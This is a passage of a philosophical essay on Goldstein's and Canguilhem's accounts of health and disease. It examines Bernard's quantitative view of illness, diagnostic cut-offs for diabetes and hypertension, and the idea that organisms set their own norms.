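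If he chooses the suffering, he may still be anxious and somewhat disordered, but Goldstein says he will no longer feel sick, because he can again realise his essential capacities to a considerable degree. This changes the theory quite a bit, because disorder was supposed to be the mark of sickness, and this man regains his health by accepting some disorder. Goldstein can say this consistently only if order matters because of what it allows a person to do. He accepts that, as a consequence, natural science alone can't establish what health is. He writes that health is a value, and the individual has to judge what is essential to his own life.

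The physician faces a similar choice when he decides which of the patient's safeguards he can remove and which he must leave because the patient would break down without them. Even to relieve a symptom, he has to know something about the patient's earlier personality and goals, and estimate realistically what further treatment could restore. Goldstein insisted that the therapist must not impose his own values. That is easier with a neurotic patient, who can weigh the alternatives, than with a patient whose injury has taken away the abstract attitude he would need to do so. Someone else has to decide for the injured patient, however much that person knows about him.

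### Is the theory circular?

Goldstein infers an organism's nature from how it behaves in its ordered states. But part of his reason for calling those states ordered is that in them the organism behaves according to its nature. Each idea seems to depend on the other, so neither could turn out to be wrong. Mitchell has a similar worry about self-actualisation. He asks whether we can know beforehand what sort of self a person will actualise, or only afterwards. If only afterwards, the concept may just make whatever happened look inevitable.

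Goldstein replied that a biologist comes to know any living thing by forming a picture of the whole organism. The biologist starts with separate observations, which don't describe the whole by themselves, and looks for a picture that would make sense of them. He uses it to judge which observations are important and revises it when new ones don't fit. Goldstein compared this to learning to ride a bicycle, where the learner makes unsuitable movements until he suddenly finds his balance. The picture is never finished, and the biologist keeps it as long as it proves fruitful.

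There is nothing wrong with going back and forth in this way, provided we could discover that our picture of the organism is wrong. A person deciphering an unknown script guesses the meaning of a word from the sentence and the meaning of the sentence from its words, and can still discover that he has guessed wrong.

Goldstein's claims about constants and preferred behaviour can be tested, because we can recognise that a patient falls less, walks straighter and finishes more tasks without knowing anything about his essential nature. If straightening the patient's tilted head had made no difference to these things, Goldstein would have had to give up the claim that the tilt was part of the patient's new order. The test works because the evidence of order is separate from the behaviour that order is meant to explain.

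Essential nature is harder to test. Suppose a physician believes that company is essential to a withdrawn patient because the patient was sociable before his injury. The physician can predict that, with enough support, the patient will go out more and become steadier. If the patient breaks down instead, the physician may have been wrong about the patient's nature, but he could also say that he went too fast or gave too little support. A real test would require him to say in advance how much support is enough and what result would change his mind. Goldstein doesn't ask for that, and "fruitfulness" is too loose a requirement to replace it. Corsi calls Goldstein's concept of nature mystifying and "romantic".

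Even a successful test would show only that the patient can live in an ordered way with more company, not that company is more essential to him than the quiet he gave up for it. Goldstein's own answer is that a person who could live either of two ordered lives must judge which one is worth living. This avoids the circle, but the standard then comes from the person's valuing and no longer from observation. It also can't be applied to animals or infants, who can't tell us their judgement. Canguilhem, who later put more weight on the power to adopt new norms than on an essential nature, faced the same difficulty.

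A physician also can't compare a patient with an earlier, healthy self if the patient has been ill from the start, as with a child born with a serious heart defect. The physician can watch how the child copes in different situations, but has to look at other children to know what an operation might make possible. Goldstein left some room for this, since he counted constants of the species alongside those of the individual. Knowledge of the species can suggest which capacities the child might gain, although it doesn't determine how much each of them will matter to that child.

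## Is disease only too much or too little of a normal function?

To decide what counted as recovery, Goldstein had to judge which capacities mattered to his patient. Many French physicians and philosophers of the nineteenth century thought medicine needed no such judgement, because a disease was only a normal process of the body running too high or too low, and anyone with the right instruments could measure it. Canguilhem called this view a dogma and devoted the first half of his thesis to it. If it is true, measurement is enough to tell health from illness, and we don't need the idea that organisms make their own norms.

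### Degrees of excitation

Earlier physicians usually thought that illness differed from health in kind. Some pictured a disease as something that enters the body, as a worm does, while the followers of Hippocrates pictured it as a struggle to restore a lost balance. According to *The Normal and the Pathological*, the newer view was that diseased states are larger or smaller amounts of healthy ones, so the typical prefixes for a disease became *hyper-* and *hypo-*. This view was appealing largely because a physician who knows how a function normally works, and in which direction it has moved, also knows which way to push it back. He can then derive treatments from physiology instead of finding them by trial and error.

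Canguilhem (2009), in *O Normal e o Patológico*, the Brazilian edition of his book, finds an early version of this view in the eighteenth-century Scottish physician John Brown. Brown held that living things stay alive by responding to stimulation, and fall ill when they get too much or too little of it. His follower Lynch drew up a scale of stimulation from 0 to 80, with perfect health at 40, and ranked diseases on it without measuring anything. He put severe smallpox and pneumonia between 60 and 70, and the physician had to lower the stimulation in such patients by bleeding, purging, diet and cold. Canguilhem finds the scale comic but consistent, since anyone who says that disease is a quantity should be able to say how much of it a patient has.

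François Broussais, a Paris physician of the early nineteenth century, made the idea famous. He thought we stay alive because our surroundings and brain continually excite the body's tissues. In his view, a lung without enough oxygen lacks its normal stimulus, while air too rich in oxygen over-excites the lung and inflames it. He called normal excitation that had become excessive "irritation", blamed it for most diseases, and bled his patients to reduce it.

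The philosopher Auguste Comte adopted "Broussais's principle" in 1828 and made it a general law of biology. In his version, disease only extends the limits within which a normal phenomenon varies, and never produces anything really new. This made disease useful for studying normal functions. A physiologist can't damage a man's brain to find out what it does, but an illness may slowly alter how it works, and the man's recovery provides a check. Comte also applied the principle to minds and societies. He thought a political crisis disturbed a society's permanent order without changing it, so the remedy was to restore that order.

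Claude Bernard, a lifelong experimenter who wanted to cure patients, held that every disease corresponds to a normal function, which it exaggerates, diminishes, disturbs or abolishes. He thought physicians could not yet explain some diseases this way because physiologists had not yet discovered the functions concerned. Bernard could measure quantities such as heat and blood sugar, whereas Broussais had spoken vaguely of excitation.

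### Bernard's example of diabetes

Bernard set out his case most fully in his 1877 lectures on diabetes. A person with untreated diabetes passes a lot of urine, is very thirsty and hungry, wastes away, and has sugar in the urine. Bernard argued that none of these symptoms is foreign to a healthy body. Even sugar in the urine fit his argument, because he had discovered that the liver makes sugar and that healthy blood always contains some. The kidneys let it into the urine only when its level in the blood passes a threshold.

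The English text of *The Normal and the Pathological* gives Bernard's threshold as "3 to 4 percent", which can't be right. Three percent would be 30 grams of sugar per litre of blood, about thirty times the healthy fasting level. The figure makes sense as 3 to 4 parts per thousand, or 3 to 4 grams per litre. The Brazilian edition prints the same percent sign, although Canguilhem gives patients' levels in grams in the same discussion. He also corrects Bernard's threshold to 1.70, which in grams per litre is close to the value in today's textbooks.

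| Glucose in the blood (grams per litre) | The same in millimoles per litre | What the figure marks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 1.0 | 3.9 to 5.6 | Usual fasting range in healthy people |
| 1.26 | 7.0 | Today's cut-off for diabetes, after fasting |
| 1.7 | 9.4 | Kidney threshold according to Canguilhem in 1943 |
| About 1.8 | About 10 | Typical kidney threshold in today's textbooks |
| 3 to 4 | 17 to 22 | Kidney threshold according to Bernard in 1877 |

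Healthy kidneys filter about 180 litres of fluid from the blood each day. If the blood contains 1 gram of glucose per litre, this fluid carries about 180 grams of glucose, and the kidneys return nearly all of it to the blood. At 1.5 grams per litre, they can still return nearly all of the 270 grams. At 2.5 grams per litre, the fluid carries more glucose than most people's kidneys can return. The excess passes into the urine and takes water with it, so the person urinates a lot and becomes thirsty. A physician who tests only the urine sees a sudden change from no sugar to sugar, although the level in the blood has risen smoothly.

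Bernard also wanted the sugar in urine to vary continuously between health and disease. He supposed that healthy urine contains a little sugar, too little to notice, although he admitted that he had never found any in animals fed without sugar or starch. Canguilhem objects that Bernard was assuming what his theory needed. Laboratories can now detect traces of glucose in healthy urine, so Bernard guessed correctly, though he had no evidence at the time.

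Bernard was also right about much more important things, on which his opponents saw differences in kind that do not exist. In 1866 Sigismond Jaccoud was teaching medical students in Paris that sugar in the blood was itself a sign of disease, and he still rejected Bernard's theory in a textbook of 1883. Two Italian physiologists claimed that when the nerves to a part of the body were cut, the warmth of that part was a special diseased heat. Bernard replied that heat differs only in amount, whether it comes from a healthy body, a sick one or a fireplace.

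### Words that already contain a judgement

Canguilhem accepts that the laws of chemistry are the same in sickness and in health, but he objects to the further claim that disease is therefore only a change in quantity. He first examines how defenders of this claim worded it. One amount can be larger than another as a matter of fact, but it is excessive only compared with an amount that somebody considers right. Bernard sometimes defined disease as a quantitative variation of normal phenomena, and sometimes as their "exaggeration, disproportion, discordance". Discordance, unlike a rise in temperature, cannot be measured with an instrument.

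If Bernard had given up such words and reported only that one man has 1 gram of glucose per litre and another has 2.5, he would have had no reason to call either man ill. *The Normal and the Pathological* argues that laboratory results would have no such value if the laboratory had no connection with a hospital. The level of calcium in a blood sample is just a number until a physician connects it with a patient's muscle spasms.

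Comte insisted that physiologists must establish the limits of the normal before they study disease, but he did not say how. He used "normal", "physiological" and "natural" interchangeably, and he defined the limits by appeal to a "harmony" of influences inside and outside the organism, which is closer to an aesthetic or moral idea than to a measurement. He also did not explain how a hardened artery resembles a healthy one, or how a failing heart resembles an athlete's. Canguilhem borrows a better example of such a resemblance from the medical historian Henry Sigerist. The number of white cells in the blood rises both during digestion and at the start of an infection, so a physician who knew only the count could not tell which was happening.

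### A smooth change can lead to something new

Canguilhem separates two claims that Bernard ran together. The first is that health and disease are *continuous*, meaning that intermediate states connect them. The second is that they are *homogeneous*, meaning that they are the same sort of thing in different amounts. We can accept continuity and still reject homogeneity. If you gradually increase the pressure on someone's skin, the sensation may change from pleasant to painful without a definite boundary, but nobody would confuse the pleasure with the pain.

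In a patient with a stomach ulcer, for example, the stomach may produce more acid than usual, which is a difference in quantity. But the most important change is that the stomach has begun to digest itself, which a healthy stomach does not do. Canguilhem grants that Bernard's account works for an isolated symptom such as the excess acid, but thinks Bernard is wrong to extend it to the illness as a whole.

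Canguilhem applied the same argument to diabetes. The kidney's threshold for sugar turned out to vary. Some people lose a lot of sugar in their urine although their blood sugar is not raised, while others have 3 grams per litre or more in their blood and lose almost none. Of two diabetics with 2.5 grams per litre before breakfast, one could lose 20 grams and the other 200. Canguilhem concluded that the kidney's behaviour can't be described entirely in quantitative terms, and that to become diabetic is in a sense to change one's kidneys.

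This conclusion goes too far. Even if people's thresholds differ, a physiologist can measure each one, so Bernard's account remains quantitative. Physiologists can now explain much of the variation by the proteins that carry glucose back into the blood. The example does show that sugar in the urine is not pathological in itself. People who inherit a fault in one of these proteins may lose sugar all their lives and remain well. Physicians now also lower diabetics' blood sugar with gliflozins, drugs that block the same protein and make patients pass tens of grams of glucose a day in their urine.

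Canguilhem also argued that diabetes is a disease of the whole organism. In 1930 and 1931 Bernardo Houssay and Alfredo Biasotti removed both the pancreas and the pituitary gland from toads and dogs. A dog that loses only its pancreas becomes severely diabetic and dies within about five weeks, but dogs that had lost both glands had much milder diabetes. So the disease could not be only a lack of insulin from the pancreas. Diabetic people also recover slowly from infections and may lose a limb to gangrene, and in Canguilhem's time pregnancy was catastrophic for a diabetic woman. He inferred that a sick person lives a different life, even in a biological sense.

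A defender of Bernard can answer that a disease can consist of measurable changes even if there are many of them. On this view, the pituitary experiments count against a theory with one cause, and a better theory would include more hormones. That answer is fair about mechanisms. But to explain why these changes together make up one illness, we have to mention what they prevent the person from doing, which a list of hormone levels doesn't include.

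Other diseases are harder for Bernard because even the continuity between health and disease is doubtful. He claimed that disease never produces new conditions, but a person with diphtheria has a bacterium in his throat that was not there before, and it is not a normal part of the throat as phosphates are a normal part of urine. Goldstein's brain-injured patients who saw with a new centre in the retina did something that healthy people do not do at all, and he warned against treating a patient's remaining abilities as leftovers of his old behaviour. Bernard's thesis is therefore false as a claim about all diseases, though it remains a serious claim about conditions such as diabetes.

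### Disease that nobody feels

Canguilhem's last objection concerns the order of discovery. Bernard wanted to start from physiology, derive a science of disease from it, and then develop treatments from that science. Canguilhem replied that discovery had mostly gone the other way. People felt ill and asked for help, and their complaints led physicians to study functions that nobody had noticed while those functions worked well. *The Normal and the Pathological* quotes an obscure physician, Victor Prus, who had argued this against Broussais in 1821. When a bony growth presses on the optic nerve and blinds a patient, physicians learn what the nerve is for.

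The surgeon René Leriche, who held Bernard's old chair at the Collège de France in Canguilhem's day, seemed at first to agree. He defined health as "life lived in the silence of organs" and disease as what disturbs people in their work and makes them suffer. But he soon withdrew the second definition, because a disease can advance without symptoms. We have more lung and kidney than we need, and may lose much of either before we notice. Leriche concluded that to define disease we must "dehumanize" it and look for damaged tissue or disturbed function.

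Canguilhem imagines a murdered man whose autopsy reveals a kidney cancer that had never troubled him. On Leriche's view there was a disease, but it is strange to attribute it to anyone, because a corpse can't be ill and the living man had no complaint. Canguilhem answers that physicians recognise such a tumour as a disease only because earlier patients with similar tumours suffered and sought help before physicians knew of the disease. Physicians can now use that knowledge to identify the disease before a patient feels ill.

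Leriche himself gave this answer some support. He observed that a gallstone may lie in a shrunken gallbladder for years without causing symptoms, and that two people may have the same anatomical damage when only one of them is ill. Damage alone therefore does not make a disease. Yet Leriche looked for the difference in how the organism functions, which a physiologist can study, rather than in what the patient is aware of.

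The argument from history shows how physicians acquired the concept of disease, but not whether the murdered man had a disease. People first recognised gold by its colour and weight, yet chemists can now show them that some of what they call gold is something else. Canguilhem concedes that a patient may be wrong about what has changed in his body and how, and he should also have conceded that a patient may be wrong to think nothing has changed. If the murdered man had lived until his tumour began to hurt, it would be odd to tell him that he had been healthy until then.

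### Diagnoses that depend on a cut-off

High blood pressure is a more difficult case for Canguilhem, because its recognition as a problem depended much more on measurement. In the early twentieth century, life insurers began to measure applicants' blood pressure and found that those with high readings died sooner, though most applicants felt well. In the 1950s two British physicians disagreed about what this meant. Robert Platt thought that people with high blood pressure formed a distinct group with a distinct disease. George Pickering replied that blood pressure varies smoothly through the population, that any dividing line is artificial, and that the disease is a matter of degree. Later evidence favoured Pickering. In 2002 the Prospective Studies Collaboration combined data on about a million adults and found that, between the ages of 40 and 69, the rate of death from stroke roughly doubled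 with each additional 20 millimetres of systolic pressure. This held down to about 115, which is well within the normal range.

Treating people by these numbers also helps them. In 1967 a US Veterans Administration trial reported on 143 men with very high diastolic pressure, between 115 and 129. Twenty-seven of those on placebo had a serious complication, against two of those on drugs. Canguilhem had argued that high blood pressure is not a mere increase, because the heart, vessels and kidneys have changed so much that the patient has a new way of life. Like Goldstein, he warned physicians against forcing the pressure back to normal at the wrong moment, and as general advice this was just as bad.

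The evidence for type 2 diabetes is more mixed. The UK Prospective Diabetes Study found in 1998 that stricter control of blood sugar in newly diagnosed patients reduced damage to the small blood vessels, especially in the eyes, by about a quarter. But in the American ACCORD trial, aiming for nearly normal blood sugar was harmful for patients at high risk of heart disease. The organisers stopped this treatment early, in 2008, after 257 patients receiving it had died, compared with 203 on ordinary treatment.

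Canguilhem was therefore wrong to treat every disease as a new way of living. A woman whose systolic pressure rises from 138 to 142 does nothing differently, and her risk rises only slightly. She may even be reclassified as diseased without any change in her blood pressure. When American cardiologists lowered their cut-off from 140/90 to 130/80 in 2017, the proportion of American adults with high blood pressure rose from about a third to nearly a half. For many common diagnoses, Pickering's description is better than Canguilhem's.

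But a smooth curve does not show where to draw a line on it, or which direction is bad. The experts who set the fasting cut-off for diabetes at 1.26 grams per litre in 1997 looked for the level above which damage to the retina becomes common. They cared about this damage because it can cause blindness. If higher blood sugar made people see better and live longer, nobody would have a reason to treat it, even if the curve were the same. Cardiologists likewise choose a cut-off by weighing the strokes they expect to prevent against the side effects of the drugs.

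This part of Canguilhem's argument holds even if the patient doesn't feel anything yet. A measured difference becomes pathological because of what it does, or is likely to do, to the organism. But he has not shown that the organism must also supply the standard for judging those effects. Someone could accept his whole argument about cut-offs and still judge the effects by survival and reproduction, as modern statistical theories of health do.

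## What does it mean for a living being to set its own norms?

Canguilhem thought the organism sets its own norms because living is already a kind of evaluating, even without a physician to judge the result. He argues this in only a few pages of his thesis, but most of what he wrote about health depends on it.

### The argument in steps

In the extracts from *The Normal and the Pathological*, Canguilhem moves between sick people, lower animals and the history of medicine, so this section sets out his argument in order.

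1. A living being can exist only under certain conditions, and its conditions keep changing, often for the worse.
2. It does not react to all changes alike. It takes in some things and expels others, and it repairs some of the damage it suffers.
3. To favour some conditions and resist others is to treat them as better and worse. This is already valuing, even if the organism is not conscious of it.
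4. A state that an organism works to reach or keep serves as a standard for its other states, so the organism has established a norm.
5. Human beings are organisms too. A sick person who calls his condition bad and looks for help is continuing, more or less knowingly, a struggle that his body had already begun. Medicine extends the same struggle by adding knowledge.
6. "Normal" in biology is therefore a term of value, and the value comes from the living being, not from the physician.

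Canguilhem called this unequal treatment of conditions *polarity*. His simplest example is digestion. An animal takes in food and gets rid of waste, and it cannot live if the process is reversed. He thought that living means preferring some conditions and excluding others, even for an amoeba.

Canguilhem also used polarity to explain Bichat's remark that living things have a pathology while planets and rivers have none. Bichat's own reason was that physical properties never depart from their natural type, so nobody has to restore them with medicines. Aristotle, however, had believed in something like a pathological mechanics, since he thought a falling stone moves naturally and a stone thrown upwards moves by violence. Galileo and Descartes abolished this distinction by treating all movements as equally natural, and Canguilhem considered the objection that perhaps biologists should do the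 same with health and disease.

Canguilhem answered that inertia made the distinction absurd in mechanics, because direction makes no difference to a moving body. A stone loses nothing by going up instead of down. But an animal is not indifferent to drought or injury, so the reason for giving up the distinction in mechanics does not apply to it.

This is a good answer, but polarity alone can't be enough. A magnet attracts one pole of another magnet and repels the other, and nobody thinks it values anything. The difference must be that the magnet doesn't depend on these reactions to exist, while an animal that stopped telling food from poison would soon die. Canguilhem's third step would otherwise imply that magnets have values, but his wording allows for this difference, because he writes that life is not indifferent to the conditions "in which it is possible".

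Some biologists even doubted that an organism's differences from others matter much to it. They pointed out that most living things die as eggs, embryos or young, before any advantage they have can help them. The French zoologist Georges Teissier replied that many early deaths do not make the differences irrelevant. A fish may lose nearly all its eggs to chance, but differences in speed still matter to the few young that hatch and have to escape predators. Canguilhem says he needs his opponents to grant only this.

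### Anomaly and disease

If organisms set their own norms, one that departs from the typical form of its species need not break any of them. Canguilhem supported this point with the etymology of "anomaly". The word comes from the Greek *omalos*, meaning even or smooth, so an anomaly is an unevenness, like a bump in the ground. He notes that the nineteenth-century zoologist Isidore Geoffroy Saint-Hilaire and a standard medical dictionary wrongly derived it from *nomos*, or law. The mistake made it easier to think of an unusual body as one that breaks a rule.

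Geoffroy Saint-Hilaire described people whose internal organs are in unusual positions and who may live long, robust lives without knowing it. In the most striking form, now called situs inversus, the organs mirror the usual arrangement, with the heart on the right. About one person in ten thousand has it. Many people with situs inversus have no trouble from it, but a sizeable minority also have faulty cilia in their airways and get repeated chest infections. The heart's position is an anomaly in both groups, but only the people with faulty cilia are ill.

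Canguilhem noticed that Geoffroy Saint-Hilaire wanted a purely descriptive science of anomalies, yet classified them by seriousness as well as complexity. Dissection can establish how complex an anomaly is, but its seriousness depends on how it affects the animal's life. Canguilhem concluded that people became interested in anomalies because some of them were harmful.

We usually notice an anomaly by comparing several individuals, whereas a disease interrupts one individual's life. Haemophilia, in which the blood clots poorly, is hard to classify. Canguilhem considered it more an anomaly than a disease, because a haemophiliac's functions work like anyone else's until he bleeds. He could live normally if animals never had to risk injury, but they do, so the anomaly becomes pathological.

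In the essay *The Normal and the Pathological*, Canguilhem makes "pathological" the contrary of "healthy". "Pathological" and "normal" are not contradictories, in the logician's sense that exactly one of them must be true of any living thing, because a sick person still has norms, and in that sense his condition is normal. A man with chronic heart failure may have a regular daily rhythm, a weight he tries to keep and a number of stairs he can climb. But these norms are worse than his old ones because they exclude him from a life he used to have and other people still have.

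Canguilhem thought that the sick man has to live in a different milieu, not just in part of his old one. Someone who becomes severely allergic to nuts, for example, must not only avoid them but also ask about the ingredients of every restaurant meal and carry a syringe on every journey. Goldstein likewise observed that his patients' environment had changed in structure as well as in size.

### Health as a margin

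Canguilhem defined health as a margin of tolerance for what he called the *infidelities* of the milieu, the ways it can change unexpectedly. One of his examples is a woman at a hospital consultation whose doctor told her to take care of herself. She answered that this was easy to say, but she had a household to look after. Canguilhem imagines what that might involve: a sick husband, a child's only trousers to mend while the child is asleep, a long walk for bread because the usual baker is closed. A healthy woman can cope with all this, but for a sick woman each interruption may be too much, even if her condition is stable when nothing disturbs her routine.

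Health in this sense includes abilities we may never use, and Canguilhem called it "a biological luxury". He described a young man who fell against a running circular saw, which cut three quarters of the way through his arm. Surgeons saved the arm, but the muscles were wasted, the hand was cold and bluish, and he could not fully bend or straighten the elbow. The man was pleased with the result because he could return to his trade as a carter or driver. Canguilhem understood why, but said the man was forgetting how much room for adaptation and improvisation he had lost, perhaps only because he had never had occasion to use it.

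Canguilhem says elsewhere that patients generally decide for themselves whether they are normal again. This man has decided that he is, but he is still less healthy than before by Canguilhem's definition. The two claims are compatible if "normal" means only that the man can live as he wants now, while "healthy" also covers what he could do if his life changed.

Since health includes this reserve, a healthy person can fall ill and recover. Canguilhem writes that life is not reversible, so recovery never restores the earlier state exactly. In his view, the repairs that life allows are really physiological innovations. A child who recovers from measles, for instance, usually gains lifelong immunity to it.

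However, recovering from a disease does not always leave a person better protected overall. Michael Mina and colleagues, in *Measles Virus Infection Diminishes Preexisting Antibodies* (2019), found that unvaccinated children who had gained protection against measles by catching it had lost between 11 and 73 per cent of their range of antibodies. This fits Canguilhem's remark that every disease reduces the power to overcome other diseases, but it means that the ability to recover is evidence of health only if we also ask what the person lost in recovering.

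The remark also explains why Canguilhem thought illness changes people's confidence in their bodies. A person who has never been ill cannot be sure how he would cope, and a first serious illness may show him that he had been taking too much for granted.

### The nursemaid and the flies

Canguilhem gives the example of a nursemaid with low blood pressure who cannot live in the mountains. She does her work perfectly well and doesn't know that her blood pressure is low, but she falls unwell when her employers take her on a mountain holiday. Her blood pressure was adequate for her work in town, and other people live in the mountains all year, so the trouble comes only from the combination of her low blood pressure and the altitude.

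Canguilhem held that one norm is superior to another if it permits everything the other permits and also something the other forbids. So a neighbour who is well in both places has a norm superior to the nursemaid's.

The rule does not determine when a narrow margin becomes an illness. The highest permanent town in the world, La Rinconada in Peru, lies at about 5,100 metres. None of us could live for long much higher than that, but we do not conclude that everyone is ill. The nursemaid's limit seems to matter because other people can go higher, and Canguilhem himself, in his account of disease, mentions the kind of life still permitted to others. He rejected the average as the source of norms, but he still seems to need a comparison with other people to say which limits are deficiencies.

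His second example comes from experiments on fruit flies by Teissier and the geneticist Philippe L'Héritier in the 1930s. They kept ordinary flies together with flies that had only stumps for wings because of a mutation called *vestigial*. The ordinary flies eliminated the others in a sheltered, closed space. When the space was exposed to moving air, the *vestigial* flies did not take off and so stayed on their food. Within three generations they made up 60 per cent of the mixed population, which never happened without the wind.

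Darwin had suggested the same explanation for the beetles of Madeira. Of about 550 species known there, some 200 could not fly, and he thought the beetles that flew most readily had often been blown out to sea. Canguilhem refused to call still air the normal milieu for flies. Wind is ordinary by the sea, where an insect without working wings may live better than one with them. A stunted wing is thus an anomaly in both settings but a disadvantage only in still air, and whether the wind is hostile depends on which flies are exposed to it.

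The experiment is strong evidence for this relation between organism and milieu, but it doesn't show any individual fly setting a norm. Each fly had the wings it inherited, and the wind affected which flies left descendants. The 60 per cent figure describes a population and doesn't measure the health of any one fly. The nursemaid's case, by contrast, is about one body that cannot change how it works when its surroundings change.

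Living well in both town and mountains is an advantage over living well in only one of them. In the fly example, however, neither kind did better in both settings, so Canguilhem's rule ranks neither above the other overall. He accepted this and held that different norms suited to different situations may be equally good.

### How Canguilhem departs from Goldstein

Canguilhem took many ideas from Goldstein, including the individual norm, the new order that follows an injury, and the view that disease affects the whole organism. In *The Normal and the Pathological*, he tries to connect Goldstein's clinical findings with ordinary pathology through the work of Hans Selye, a physiologist who studied bodily stress and found that repeated tension changes the outer layer of the adrenal glands. Canguilhem thought it conceivable that prolonged catastrophic behaviour could lead first to high blood pressure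 and later to damage such as a stomach ulcer. The ulcer example is weaker now, because Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed in the 1980s that a bacterium causes many ulcers.

Goldstein and Canguilhem disagreed mainly about how much health depends on fitting one's milieu. Canguilhem agreed that health requires an adequate milieu, but did not think this was enough. A person whose body suits his present circumstances perfectly may still be in danger if they change, and Canguilhem thought they always might. He wrote that a human being is truly healthy only when capable of several norms, and so "more than normal".

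Canguilhem therefore gave more importance to risk than Goldstein did. Goldstein had also connected health with taking risks, but he thought they were worth taking because they allow an organism to realise its nature. Canguilhem valued the power to take risks more for its own sake, and even said that we prize health because we can abuse it. For example, a student who stays up all night and is well again the next day has health to spare.

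Canguilhem defined health without appealing to an essential nature. Health in the absolute sense is an organism's initial indeterminacy, its capacity to set norms that nothing has yet fixed. This definition avoids having to find out what someone's nature is, but growing up reduces that indeterminacy without seeming to make us less healthy. An adult who has spoken one language from birth will find it harder than a baby to acquire the sounds of another, and we do not think she is less healthy for it. Canguilhem must either allow that some norms are worth settling into, as Goldstein did, or say which kinds of indeterminacy belong to health.

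Canguilhem gives Darwinian variation a much larger role than Goldstein does. Teissier held that every wild species contains some eccentric individuals with mutant genes, and that selection may favour them if conditions become critical. Canguilhem inferred that we should treat an unusual individual as an attempt rather than a failed copy of the species, and judge its value by whether its way of living eventually succeeds. He argued that if every departure from the type were pathological, and some later became typical, the normal would have come from the pathological.

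In *De la science des monstres*, Vagelli (2018) traces part of this view to experiments in which the embryologist Étienne Wolff produced malformations in chick embryos. According to Vagelli, Canguilhem held that all living forms are equivalent at the outset, and that studying malformed ones helps us understand normal development. In wartime lectures, Canguilhem considered the idea that an anomaly is often something normal occurring at the wrong time. A cleft lip is an example, because the parts of the upper lip are separate in every early embryo and usually join later.

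Canguilhem wrote that, strictly speaking, there are no failed forms. This is acceptable only if it means that we can't tell from a form's unusualness whether it will succeed. Some malformed embryos cannot survive outside the womb in any milieu that we know of. Canguilhem can still say that such a form failed in its attempt to live, since on his view a form's fate decides its value, but then it is equal to other forms only for a short time.

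### What creating a norm adds to adapting

Norm-setting, unlike adaptation, is a capacity to deal with conditions the organism does not already fit. An organism is adapted if it fits the conditions it lives in, usually because it or its ancestors have met them before. The flies with stunted wings were adapted to the wind in this sense, although none of them had changed how it lived.

When a healthy person moves to the mountains, he breathes faster within hours, and over several weeks his body makes more red blood cells to carry oxygen. A doctor at sea level might find his new count abnormally high, but it suits the altitude. Jonathan Sholl, in *Contextualizing Medical Norms* (2016), compares Canguilhem's idea of flexible functions with *allostasis*, in which a body stays viable by changing its own settings instead of holding them constant. The comparison fits this case, but it also suggests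 that "creating" may be too strong a word for adopting a norm that is new to the body, because low oxygen triggers an inherited response that works in much the same way in most of us.

The immune system is a better candidate. Canguilhem quotes the biologist Émile Guyénot, who marvelled that an organism can find a useful reaction to substances that neither it nor its kind has ever met. Guyénot thought this happened instantly, but a first antibody response usually takes days or weeks. Immunologists have since discovered that developing immune cells shuffle gene segments to make a huge variety of receptors, and that the cells whose receptors happen to bind an invader multiply. Some then mutate further, and selection favours those that bind best. The organism inherits this procedure, but not the particular antibody it produces. This is Darwinian variation within one body, so "creation" seems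 a fair description here.

Canguilhem thought a living being could set norms without consciously inventing them. Ivan Moya-Diez and Matteo Vagelli explain in *Georges Canguilhem on Sex Determination* that, for him, what we define as normal results from living organisms' constant activity of choice and preference. In his wartime lectures, he applied this idea to people we would now call intersex. The surgeon Louis Ombrédanne had come to think that such a patient's true sex was the one that could show itself in action, rather than the one a physician might infer from the organs inside the abdomen. Ombrédanne called this giving function priority over form, but Canguilhem replied that it was really a choice.

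He said that form usually gives such a clear indication, and function such a strong push, that neither the person nor anyone else notices a choice. The choice becomes noticeable when both form and function are ambiguous. He thought that upbringing and social pressure strongly influence the outcome, so the person does not choose with perfect freedom. For Canguilhem, a living being makes a choice whenever more than one outcome is possible and it gives up one of them.

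That definition is too broad, because it would include a tossed coin, which could land on either side but doesn't choose. The patient differs from the coin in living by the result and resisting attempts to reverse it. We can then say that an organism creates a norm, in a modest sense, if its conditions allow several workable responses, its own activity settles on one, and it maintains that response as a standard. Canguilhem would probably want to say more, but even this modest sense excludes the coin and the individual fly.

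Organisms can also change their milieu instead of their bodies. Canguilhem writes that life institutes its own milieu as well as submitting to one, and so posits values in both the milieu and the organism. Human beings do this on a large scale. Canguilhem observed that a short-sighted person would be normal in a farming or herding society but abnormal in the navy. People created both the ships that made short sight a problem and the spectacles that may solve it, so a human population can make an anomaly pathological, or harmless again, without any change in the body. Canguilhem therefore thought that the problem of the pathological in human beings could not be strictly biological.

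### Reading human values into nature

An amoeba that moves away from acid is responding to chemicals. Critics may object that it no more "prefers" clean water than a river "seeks" the sea, and that Canguilhem has projected human valuing onto it. If they are right, the third step of his argument is a metaphor, and it doesn't follow that life sets norms.

Canguilhem was aware of the danger and replied that he did not ascribe human content to vital norms. The amoeba need not think that acid is bad or feel relief when it escapes. He also warned against taking the expressions "natural selection" and "the healing power of nature" literally, since they compare nature to animal breeders and physicians. If we imagine that life before humans pursued goals as we do, we fall into what the philosopher Henri Bergson called an illusion of retroactivity. But Canguilhem thought the comparison also hides the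 true order of dependence, in which humans have breeding and medicine because they are living beings that cannot be indifferent to their conditions.

He then asked how human consciousness could set norms if life did not already do so "in embryo". This reply is weaker, because things often arise from ingredients that lack their properties. Water is wet, for example, but is made up of molecules that are not. Human valuing must have developed from something, but that might have been reactions that involved no valuing.

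Canguilhem offered medicine as an objective sign that sick beings find their condition bad, since humans have practised it everywhere and at all times. He spoke of a "universal subjectivity", meaning that this reaction is not just one person's taste. Some animals also treat themselves. In 2024 Isabelle Laumer and colleagues described a wild orangutan in Sumatra that chewed the leaves of a medicinal plant and put them on a wound on its face. Such behaviour makes it harder to draw a sharp line at human beings, but we can infer very little about amoebas from a close relative of ours.

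A weaker version of Canguilhem's claim survives the objection. Some conditions let an amoeba go on living and others destroy it, and its own activity tends to keep it in the first kind. There is therefore a standard by which conditions are better or worse for the amoeba, even if it feels nothing. But this version doesn't claim that the amoeba evaluates conditions as a person does. Canguilhem's talk of preference in cells is best understood in this limited sense, and his argument is somewhat weaker when he relies on the richer one.

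### Preferring a state does not make it good

A second objection is that even if organisms have preferences, preferring a state does not make it good. An immune system may attack harmless pollen or the body's own joints. At high altitude, some people's bodies make so many red blood cells that their blood thickens, and they suffer from headaches, breathlessness and exhaustion. Their bodies actively maintain the high count, so it is a norm by Canguilhem's fourth step, even though it makes them ill.

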